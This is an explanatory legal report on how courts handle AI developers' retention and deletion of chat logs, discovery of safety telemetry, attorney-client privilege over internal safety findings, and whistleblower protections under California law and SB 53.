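In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang's order and therefore had to substitute more than a million in the sample of 20 million it later handed over. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times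 Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

Whether data was compressed or deleted could be important. Compressed data still exists, so OpenAI can argue that it isn't lost and that the only issue is who pays to restore it. For deleted data, the publishers want the court to presume that the logs would have shown substantial copying, which under Rule 37(e) would require them to prove intent. They also rely on Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a discovery order without proof of that intent. A company under an explicit preservation order therefore faces a greater risk of sanctions than one under only the ordinary duty to preserve.

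### Google's self-deleting staff chats

Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. When Epic Games sued over Google's app store in August 2020, Google left this setting in place. It told the several hundred employees under the litigation hold to decide for themselves which chats to save.

Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google "fell strikingly short" of its duty. Google could have turned on chat history for everyone under the hold, and he found that it had intended to keep the chats from being used in the case. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but juries don't give reasons, so we don't know how much the inference contributed to the verdict.

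Two other judges criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction. Judge Amit Mehta, who found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, wrote that sanctions wouldn't change his decision on liability, but warned that Google "may not be so lucky" in the next case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over advertising technology. She wrote that its conduct might well be sanctionable, but she didn't need the missing chats to decide the case.

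Safety staff at an AI developer could discuss an alarming rate of some behaviour in a chat that is automatically deleted the next day, even after the company has received a legal complaint about that behaviour. A formal report may survive while the messages showing when managers first heard of the problem do not. Google changed its chat-deletion setting for employees under a legal hold in February 2023, so the technical fix was evidently not very difficult.

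### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car sent its recordings of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and deleted its own copy.

Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer, along with traces showing that the upload had succeeded. Tesla later found the file on its own servers. Its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose. That month a federal jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

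Because the plaintiffs recovered the data, a judge following Rule 37(e) would have no permanent loss to remedy. Other discovery rules cover false or incomplete answers, and the plaintiffs could tell the jury about their search. They recovered the data because they had physical access to a second copy, which people suing chatbot developers lack. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his devices, but a user's phone doesn't hold the company's classifier scores or its reviewers' notes. If the developer wrongly reports that those records don't exist, the family has no device from which a hacker could recover them.

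### Privacy limits and record-keeping duties

European privacy law pushes companies to delete data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and gives people a right to have it erased in many circumstances. Data needed to bring or defend legal claims is exempt. But an American court order doesn't by itself count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because the obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state. This conflict helps explain why the October 2025 agreement let OpenAI stop preserving data from European requests.

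The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and technical documents for ten years. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but an employer that uses one to rank applicants may have to keep its own logs for much longer than the developer's 30 days.

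For general-purpose models, the more important retention periods are in the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories must keep descriptions of their safety evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing a model, and the data they gather on serious incidents for at least five years.

New York's RAISE Act would originally have required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. The March 2026 amendments replaced most of the act's text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53, which requires much less record-keeping. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither approach sets a general minimum period for keeping ordinary chat logs.

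In practice, the duties to keep safety records and to delete personal data conflict less than they seem to, because the AI laws mostly concern tests, analyses and incidents, while privacy law mostly restricts information about identifiable people. A developer can delete chats after 30 days and keep an anonymous prevalence report for ten years without breaking either. But nobody will then be able to check the report against the conversations.

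### An example with a 30-day deadline

Suppose a user talks to a chatbot about suicide and deletes the chat the same day. A classifier flags the conversation on day 1, and the company's software will erase it on day 30. On day 20 a lawyer writes that the user was injured after following the chatbot's advice and intends to sue in federal court.

The duty to preserve applies from day 20 at the latest. The unread flag on day 1 probably didn't trigger it, because many flags are false. If a reviewer had opened the conversation on day 3 and learned that the user was in hospital, the duty might have begun then.

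| Record | Must the company keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged conversation, with the model's reasoning and tool use | Yes | It is the central evidence and will disappear on day 30 |
| The user's other conversations | Yes, if they bear on the user's condition or reliance on the chatbot | Both sides will argue about what caused the injury |
| Classifier score, threshold and model version | Yes | They show what the system detected and how it responded |
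| Reviewers' notes and staff messages about the account | Yes | They show who knew, and when |
| Dashboards and reports on the same behaviour | Yes, if they bear on what the company knew | The user may claim that the company knew of a wider problem |
| Other users' conversations | Usually not all of them | A de-identified sample may be enough to check the rate |

The company has ten days to suspend deletion for this account and to tell the relevant staff to keep their messages. If it does nothing and the chat is deleted on day 30, a court will probably find that it did not take reasonable steps to preserve the chat. The user's screenshots, if there are any, may replace part of the text but not the score or the reasoning. A judge who found prejudice could let the jury hear about the deletion. The judge could allow a presumption against the company only if there were evidence of intent, such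 as a message in which a manager told engineers to let the deadline pass.

If the letter had arrived on day 40 and the company had no earlier reason to expect a claim, the deletion would have been lawful and Rule 37(e) would provide no sanction. The company would still have to keep whatever had survived. Under Anthropic's policy, that could include the conversation itself, because the classifier had flagged it.

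## How internal findings reach the other side in court

Plaintiffs have to request the monitoring data a developer has kept, because the developer doesn't have to volunteer all of it. The developer can object that a request is irrelevant, costs too much to meet, exposes other users or would reveal legal advice. In the largest dispute so far, which concerned 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's privacy objection failed. Privilege is a stronger defence, but it mostly protects what lawyers said about a finding, and the finding itself can still be obtained in discovery.

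### From request to production

In American federal courts, a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence, provided the demand is proportionate to the case. Judges weigh the likely value of the material against the cost of producing it, the amount at stake and which side has access to the information. This last factor usually helps people suing AI developers, since only the developer has the telemetry.

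The plaintiff's lawyers may not know what to ask for, because they may not know what the company calls its classifiers or which team runs the monitoring dashboard. But they can make the company provide a witness to answer questions on chosen topics, such as how it scores conversations for self-harm, and then request records from the systems the witness describes. In a case like the Raine family's, they would want the scores with their original dates, a record of which employees viewed Adam's account, and any internal reports on similar users. The dates and the access record would help show what the company knew about Adam, and the reports would show what it knew about the general risk.

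If the company refuses to hand over documents, the two sides have to negotiate before the plaintiff can ask a judge to compel production. The documents it then produces usually stay confidential at first, because a protective order limits who may see them (typically the lawyers, their experts and the court) and bars their use outside the case. The public may see a document once someone files it with an important motion or shows it at trial, unless the company persuades the judge to seal it. *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (Spoto, 2025) reported that internal documents from social media companies became public in October 2025, shortly before a trial in Los Angeles. The plaintiff's lawyers can therefore know about a contradiction between a company's records and its public statements for a year or more before they can tell the public.

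### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The copyright suit that led to the order to preserve deleted chats also raised the question of how many ChatGPT conversations a plaintiff may see. In May 2024, The New York Times and other publishers asked for conversations related to their content. OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search for them. It compresses old conversations for storage and can search only a few details, such as the date, until it decompresses them.

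The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers eventually accepted. In August 2025 they picked the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began decompressing them and removing identifying details.

In October the two sides disagreed about the terms of their agreement. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample and hand over whatever was relevant. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, regardless of any agreement. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and its own "exhaustive de-identification" didn't protect users adequately. She also cited a California case in which a judge ordered Anthropic to give music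 publishers an entire sample of 5 million records.

OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order. It pointed out that by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, had any particular connection to their work. The rest belonged to people who had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. De-identification removes names, contact details and account numbers, but a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, since Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. It argued that the California case was no precedent because Anthropic had offered the full sample voluntarily.

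OpenAI proposed instead to find the relevant conversations with search terms and software that matches sequences of words. For everything else, the publishers could analyse metadata and classifier output without reading anyone's chats. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) called the conversations OpenAI wanted to hand over "cherry-picked", which is a little unfair because both sides would have designed the search.

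Wang had already given her main answer on 3 December, when she declined to reconsider. She found that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defences because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she thought three safeguards were enough to protect privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That is the deferential test for reviewing a magistrate judge's discovery order, so his decision doesn't mean he would have chosen the same solution.

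Bloomberg Law reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal.

People suing over safety could use the same arguments, and they have even more reason to want the conversations themselves. Suppose unsafe help with self-harm occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the rate OpenAI measured per reply for GPT-5.4. A sample of 20 million would contain about 740 cases. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce roughly 670 correct flags and 20,000 false ones. An expert would have to read the flagged conversations to tell which flags were correct, but for most of the copyright sample OpenAI proposed providing only a classifier's output.

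But a random sample of separate conversations would miss a danger that develops over months. Flags on Adam Raine's conversations rose from a few a week to more than 20, and seeing that trend requires linking conversations by the same user. Linking them also makes the user much easier to identify. A judge in a safety case might therefore order the developer to produce records from fewer users but more of each one's history, which would intrude more on each person's privacy than the copyright order did.

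### Why a favourable figure opens the data behind it

Wang's reasoning about OpenAI's defences reflects the old fairness principle that a party can't rely on the helpful part of its evidence and hide the rest. The principle was applied most clearly to AI testing in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, where it worked in the developer's favour.

The publishers' investigators had prompted Claude to see whether it would reproduce song lyrics. In December 2025 the court treated the prompts as work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally can't see. But the publishers planned to have witnesses testify about the results. According to Cox and Dabdoub (2026) in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* the publishers therefore had to turn over every prompt and output that investigators and client witnesses had used after the suit began, including the failed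 attempts. The court explained that a party supplying "the numerator" must let its opponent discover "the denominator". Prompts that lawyers had drafted but no testifying witness had used stayed protected.

The same principle would apply to a developer whose expert testified that its model helped with violent wrongdoing in only 15.9 of every 100,000 replies. The plaintiff could ask for the sample, the labelling model's instructions and error rates, and a list of the traffic left out. It could also ask whether the company had run the measurement in other weeks and got worse results. A developer that can't defend the whole set of measurements would do better to leave the figure out of its case.

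A developer that publishes a figure outside court doesn't normally waive privilege over its lawyers' advice on the same subject, because it hasn't disclosed the advice or relied on it in a lawsuit. But most telemetry isn't privileged in the first place. If a system card gives a harassment rate and a plaintiff alleges that the rate misled customers, the data behind the rate is plainly relevant.

### What privilege covers

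When the client is a company, attorney-client privilege can cover messages from junior employees. Many messages have both a legal and a business purpose, and most federal courts decide whether these are privileged based on the main purpose.

Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. Suppose an engineer writes to a company lawyer that a safeguard fails in 8% of long conversations and asks whether the company must warn users. The company can withhold the message, but if the plaintiff's lawyer asks the engineer under oath how often the safeguard fails, the engineer has to answer. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, states that this applies even to employees who learned the number only from a privileged report.

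Ordinary business analysis also falls outside the privilege, even if a lawyer requested a copy or the file has a legal-sounding name. In a copyright case against Meta, Magistrate Judge Hixson (2025) ruled that an entry headed "LEGAL_REVIEW" wasn't privileged, because an employee who was not a lawyer had written it while applying a business compliance policy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook investigated other apps that might have misused its users' data. A magistrate judge ruled that the investigation wasn't privileged as a whole, but Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, kept arguing that they didn't have to hand over messages between employees who weren't lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) found that it should have been obvious that these messages were likely to be useful evidence, and ordered the company and the firm to pay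 about $925,000.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud suspect's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged, even though the suspect later sent them to his lawyers. Claude is not a lawyer, and under its privacy policy, what users typed wasn't confidential. An analyst who pastes an alarming safety report into a consumer chatbot and asks about the legal risk may therefore create another document that the plaintiff can obtain.

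Weak privilege claims can still delay a case. By March 2026, Meta had dropped privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents in the social media litigation, months after fact-gathering had closed. The plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions for the "extremely belated production", according to *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026).

### The OpenAI privilege rulings

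OpenAI tried to withhold several kinds of records in the copyright litigation, including some about model safety. On 1 October 2025, the court rejected most of OpenAI's claims after reading the disputed documents privately. Favro describes the decisions in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*.

One record was a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI said that its employees and lawyers had written the prompts after its in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance. But nobody had marked the spreadsheet privileged or confidential, and it contained no comments from the lawyers. The court considered it a business document and held that it wasn't privileged, even though two entries suggested contacting the lawyers.

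The messages produced more mixed results:

| Record | Ordered produced | Stayed protected |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of prompts and outputs | All of it | Nothing |
| Emails on training ChatGPT models | A general question between employees | A passage repeating earlier legal advice |
| Slack messages on technical problems and risks | Most of the disputed passages | Two passages recording lawyers' advice |
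| Slack messages on model safety and training | Employees considering whether to ignore legal advice, and asking whether the lawyers had replied | Lawyers' legal concerns |
| Slack channel set up for legal advice | Messages that neither sought nor gave advice | Messages that did |

OpenAI had created the channel at its general counsel's direction and argued that this made everything in it privileged. The court disagreed and assessed each message separately, as it would emails. This rule is sensible because otherwise a company could move all its safety discussions into a channel that includes a lawyer and never have to disclose any of them.

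Attorney-client privilege didn't protect the employees' messages about ignoring legal advice, because the employees didn't say what the advice was. The company had to hand the messages over. A jury could then learn that staff had thought about disregarding the lawyers without learning what the lawyers had told them, which may leave a worse impression than the full exchange would have.

Wang went further in November 2025, in a dispute over two datasets of pirated books that OpenAI had deleted in 2022. OpenAI had first said that it deleted them because it was no longer using them, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. She ruled that it couldn't give a reason and later claim privilege over it. She also held that OpenAI had put its good faith in dispute by denying that it had knowingly infringed copyright, so the authors were entitled to examine the basis for that claim of good faith,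 including lawyers' communications about the deletion. OpenAI asked Stein to overturn the decision.

Her reasoning about good faith is open to challenge, because a defendant who merely denies acting knowingly hasn't necessarily relied on a lawyer's advice. If other courts adopt it, though, it could affect cases under California's SB 53, which excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A developer that used this defense might have to reveal what its lawyers had told it about the statement.

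### Meta's lawyers and the researchers' findings

Under the crime-fraud exception, a company also loses privilege over legal advice if it sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. A judge can read the disputed documents privately before deciding whether the exception applies, and the standard for doing so is low. In the copyright case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* required only enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that this private review might reveal evidence that the exception applies.

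The test of the exception that matters most for AI developers concerns Meta's research on teenagers. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had broken the city's consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents, then demanded four of them back in 2025, saying they contained legal advice. In the four documents, which were chats from November 2022 to July 2023, Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them. When these chats took place, users' families and others were already suing Meta in federal court over harm to teenagers.

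The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, describes four Meta documents that Judge Yvonne Williams had read. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned changes to a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their work.

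The District also argued that Meta had waived its privilege through its public statements. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissioned research and then deliberately brushed it "under the carpet". Judge Williams rejected this argument, because the executive hadn't disclosed any legal advice and the District hadn't claimed that Meta made the statement to gain an advantage in a lawsuit. So a company can publicly contradict its own privileged documents without losing the privilege.

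The judge instead ruled for the District under the crime-fraud exception. In D.C., the exception also covers misconduct other than crime and fraud if it is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and the District had to show only probable cause. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its potential liability. In a footnote, she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had actually done so, so the order does not prove that its lawyers suppressed research.

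Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Judge Williams to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she refused in January 2026, saying that the company couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the communications. She also gave a new reason, that the messages were themselves "direct evidence" of consumer fraud.

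A week later, on 12 January, the federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang agreed that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could lose its protection, but he found no such destruction. The first two documents discussed a possible change to the proposal for a study called MYST, and the researchers never made the change. In the third he found talk of redesigning the study but no instruction to alter evidence. The slides in the fourth did change after the lawyers suggested edits.

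Kang relied heavily on Meta's assurance that it still had the earlier versions of everything. He ordered it to produce them, so that the plaintiffs could compare the text before and after the lawyers' advice. He also left the plaintiffs free to try again, because his ruling would be missing "a fundamental premise" if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. In May he rejected another attempt to obtain the messages about the slides but ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

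On 15 January, a California state judge also sided with Meta. She ruled that advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it is privileged, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before the case is over. The court refused in July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The refusal left Judge Williams's order in force without finding that she was right.

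### Law or facts?

The D.C. and federal judges disagreed about both, though more of the difference comes from the law. Judge Williams applied the probable-cause standard, while federal courts in California require the party attacking the privilege to show that the exception more likely than not applies. She also treated advice to obscure liability as enough, whereas Kang wanted evidence that somebody had destroyed or irreversibly altered something. Kang cited the difference in governing law as one reason he reached a different conclusion.

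Kang also considered sworn statements from the employees involved, which Judge Williams declined to consider. This probably explains why they read the first two documents differently. Williams found probable cause that Meta had followed the advice, and Kang found that the proposed change never happened.

Imagining that the judges had exchanged records helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Judge Williams could still have ruled against Meta if she had known that every earlier version survived, because her reasoning didn't depend on anything being lost. Kang might well have changed his mind if he had learned that the earlier versions were gone.

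Both approaches have a serious weakness. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, objects that nearly all advice on reducing legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove. For example, lawyers routinely tell employees who are only guessing not to write "this is negligence" in an email. The Chamber is right that "obfuscating" is too vague to separate this advice from misconduct, though it represents businesses that would like a broad privilege.

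Kang's approach, however, only works if there is an earlier version to compare. An old draft shows what changed if a lawyer persuades a researcher to delete a paragraph, but if the lawyer persuades the researcher not to ask the question at all, there is no old draft and no destroyed evidence. The third Meta document, about redesigning a study, comes close to this. An AI developer could do the same by dropping a category from its classifier before anyone had counted the cases.

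Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over the federal litigation, suggested a simpler answer during a trial in August 2026. Meta wanted to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She said the privilege wouldn't cover changes that "a lawyer with a business hat on" had told him to make, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She considers a lawyer's comments on ongoing research mainly business advice. If she is right, the privilege never applied to those comments, and a plaintiff doesn't need to prove fraud to see them.

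She still protected one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, and said she would assess each communication separately. She also doubted that Sattizahn's virtual reality work was relevant, and a state judge had already restricted his testimony in a similar case. But she said that when privileged advice leads to a change in a report, the researcher can still testify about what the original contained. For a plaintiff comparing an AI developer's internal findings with its system card, the original findings would usually matter more than the lawyer's message.

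### Running safety tests under lawyers' direction

Some developers may try to protect bad results from disclosure by having lawyers commission the tests. Eichen and colleagues, all from a law firm that advises on AI, discussed how to do this for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They wrote that no court had ruled directly on whether privilege covers such testing, but they expected it to apply if lawyers directed the testing so they could advise on compliance with particular laws.

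The best precedent for this arrangement comes from the retailer Target, which ran one investigation of a large data breach for business purposes and a separate one for its outside lawyers. A court found the lawyers' investigation privileged. Eichen and colleagues recommend the same division for AI, with different teams and vendors, an engagement letter that states the legal purpose, and reports that connect each result to a possible liability. A test of whether a hiring model discriminates by race fits this description well, unlike a general test of how often a model makes things up.

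Production monitoring fits even less well. A developer runs its classifiers to improve the product, enforce its rules and decide on releases, and would do so even if it had no lawyers. Sending the weekly report to the legal department wouldn't change the report's main purpose. The table shows how a court would probably treat the records if a developer received a legal complaint and its outside lawyers then commissioned a special test of its self-harm safeguards.

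| Record | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyers' memo on liability | Yes | It is legal advice |
| The test report written for that memo | Probably | Its main purpose is legal, if few people receive it |
| The failure rate on the engineers' existing dashboard | No | It comes from ordinary monitoring |
| The fact that the safeguard fails | No | Witnesses can be asked about it |
| An engineer's plan for fixing the safeguard | Probably not | Its main purpose is to improve the product |

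To preserve the privilege, the company should show the report only to employees who need it for their work, and Eichen and colleagues advise keeping that group as small as possible. The group may include the engineers who repair the safeguard but leave out a team building the next model, which could then repeat the mistake. Giving the report to a regulator or an outside researcher can waive the privilege, sometimes for related documents too. Eichen and colleagues therefore consider it safest to disclose nothing, or only a minimal, high-level account. This is reasonable advice for winning a lawsuit, but another developer can't fix the same weakness without knowing which prompts exposed it.

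The developer also can't use the results selectively in court. If it wants to show a jury that its lawyers' test found the safeguards adequate, it will probably have to hand over the rest of the testing. Privilege is therefore most useful for results that the company never expects to rely on.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by separating the technical findings from the legal analysis. Its engineers would write a factual report that they could share with other teams and regulators, knowing that a plaintiff might one day read it. The lawyers would write their own memo on what the findings meant for the company's liability, and only the memo would be privileged. The company would give up some protection for the test results, but it would have had to disclose the underlying facts anyway if somebody asked about them directly.

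## How employees can report a gap

A company's engineers know which internal records exist, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer often has to guess, so an engineer may be the first person to notice that a published safety figure is wrong. How safely the engineer can report the error depends on who receives the report and whether the problem breaks a law. In California, an engineer may have better protection for reporting a misleading sales document than for reporting a danger to users' lives.

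Suppose the engineer works in San Francisco for a large developer and maintains a dashboard on self-harm. According to the published system card, 4 in every 100,000 replies give unsafe help with self-harm. The dashboard has shown 12 in every 100,000 for six weeks, but the sales team is still sending the card to schools. The engineer has checked that both figures cover the same kind of traffic and come from the same classifier, and a hand-checked sample confirms the difference.

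### Telling a manager

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee is protected even if the suspicion is wrong, as long as it was reasonable. But the law doesn't cover reports of dangerous but legal conduct, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

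The engineer's message is therefore much more likely to be protected if it reads "The self-harm rate is three times what we're telling schools" than if it reads "The self-harm rate is 12 in 100,000." The first version describes a possible deception of customers, which is illegal, rather than just a problem with the product.

An engineer who finds a gap can report it to a manager in writing. This raises few confidentiality problems, because the engineer can usually show a manager anything the manager is cleared to see. It may also be enough, since the manager can have the public safety statement corrected. If the manager does nothing, the message is still evidence of what the company knew.

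If the company fires the engineer, the engineer has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule is fairly generous to employees, though a lawsuit can still take years.

### The anonymous channel and the board

SB 53 requires large developers to set up an internal process for anonymous reports. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a "covered employee" can use it to report in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at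 least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer in the example might not qualify, since the law's list of critical safety incidents doesn't include a chatbot's bad advice to one suicidal user. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risk. The law excludes contractors, even though developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. Late changes to the bill narrowed the list of protected jobs, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

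An anonymous report may be easy to trace if only five people open the self-harm dashboard. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the person who made a report. It also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore be identified and lose a retaliation claim, even though they used the channel properly.

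The channel can also be slow. If the engineer reports on 2 January, the first update is due in early February, and the directors might not see the report until the end of March. Once they have seen it, they would find it hard to deny that they were warned, and Delaware law can hold directors liable for knowingly ignoring such warnings. The engineer could write to a director directly, but section 1102.5 doesn't mention directors, so the engineer would have to make the plausible argument that a director counts as a person with authority over employees.

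### Dangers too small for SB 53

The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The table shows how this threshold applies to different dashboards.

| What the dashboard shows | Does SB 53 protect a report of the danger itself? |
|---|---|
| The model gives expert help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands | Yes, if a covered employee makes the report |
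| The model gives individual users unsafe help with self-harm | No |
| A user is planning a shooting that could kill ten people | No |
| The model contributes to hundreds of separate deaths over a year | Probably not, because they don't arise from a single incident |
| People direct the model to carry out very damaging cyberattacks | No, because the law covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight |

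In all five cases, section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reports that the company broke a law, for example by advertising a false rate. Protection is missing for reports of dangers about which the company has said nothing false. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be enough to qualify for protection, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

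The Tumbler Ridge shooting illustrates the gap. If an OpenAI investigator had recommended calling the police, as the plaintiffs allege, and had gone to an outside authority when the company didn't call them, SB 53 wouldn't have protected the investigator. The law wasn't in force in June 2025. Even if it had been, a human carried out the attack, and the casualties were below the law's threshold even counting the injured, whom Bond puts at around two dozen. Section 1102.5 might not have helped either, because no law clearly required OpenAI to call the police.

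In another dispute, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone doesn't show who is right. Child safety isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so to be protected as a whistleblower she would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

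### State and federal regulators

For the engineer in the example, the California attorney general is probably the best official recipient, because that office enforces both SB 53 and the state's consumer laws. Any employee can report a suspected violation there, and a covered employee can also report a catastrophic risk. However, SB 53 doesn't require the office to keep the report confidential, and LawAI doubts that the office has a clear mandate to act when no law has been broken. The office may also need more technical expertise. Ganz and Koch report that it had announced it was hiring an AI expert, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

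The penalties for retaliation are also small. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the engineer's own lawsuit is the more serious threat. A judge can order temporary relief before trial, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

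The FTC can also act on a misleading system card, but it has no comprehensive programme to protect or reward people who report to it, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill, introduced in October 2026, would create one. Until then, a Californian who reports to the FTC has to rely on section 1102.5, which also covers suspected violations of federal law.

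The SEC has the strongest federal whistleblower programme. Anyone can report a possible securities violation, anonymously if they use a lawyer, and can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Federal law prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report to the SEC. The engineer would need to link the figure of 4 in 100,000 to investors, for example through an offering document that repeated it. If the figure appeared only in material for schools, the case for a securities violation would be weak.

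The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud internally. The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) implies that employees of a private developer have to report suspected securities fraud to the SEC to get federal protection.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bans any action that impedes someone from contacting its staff about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of a contract can be enough to break the rule. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC didn't know of anyone the form had stopped from contacting it. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies. In 2023 the energy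 company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

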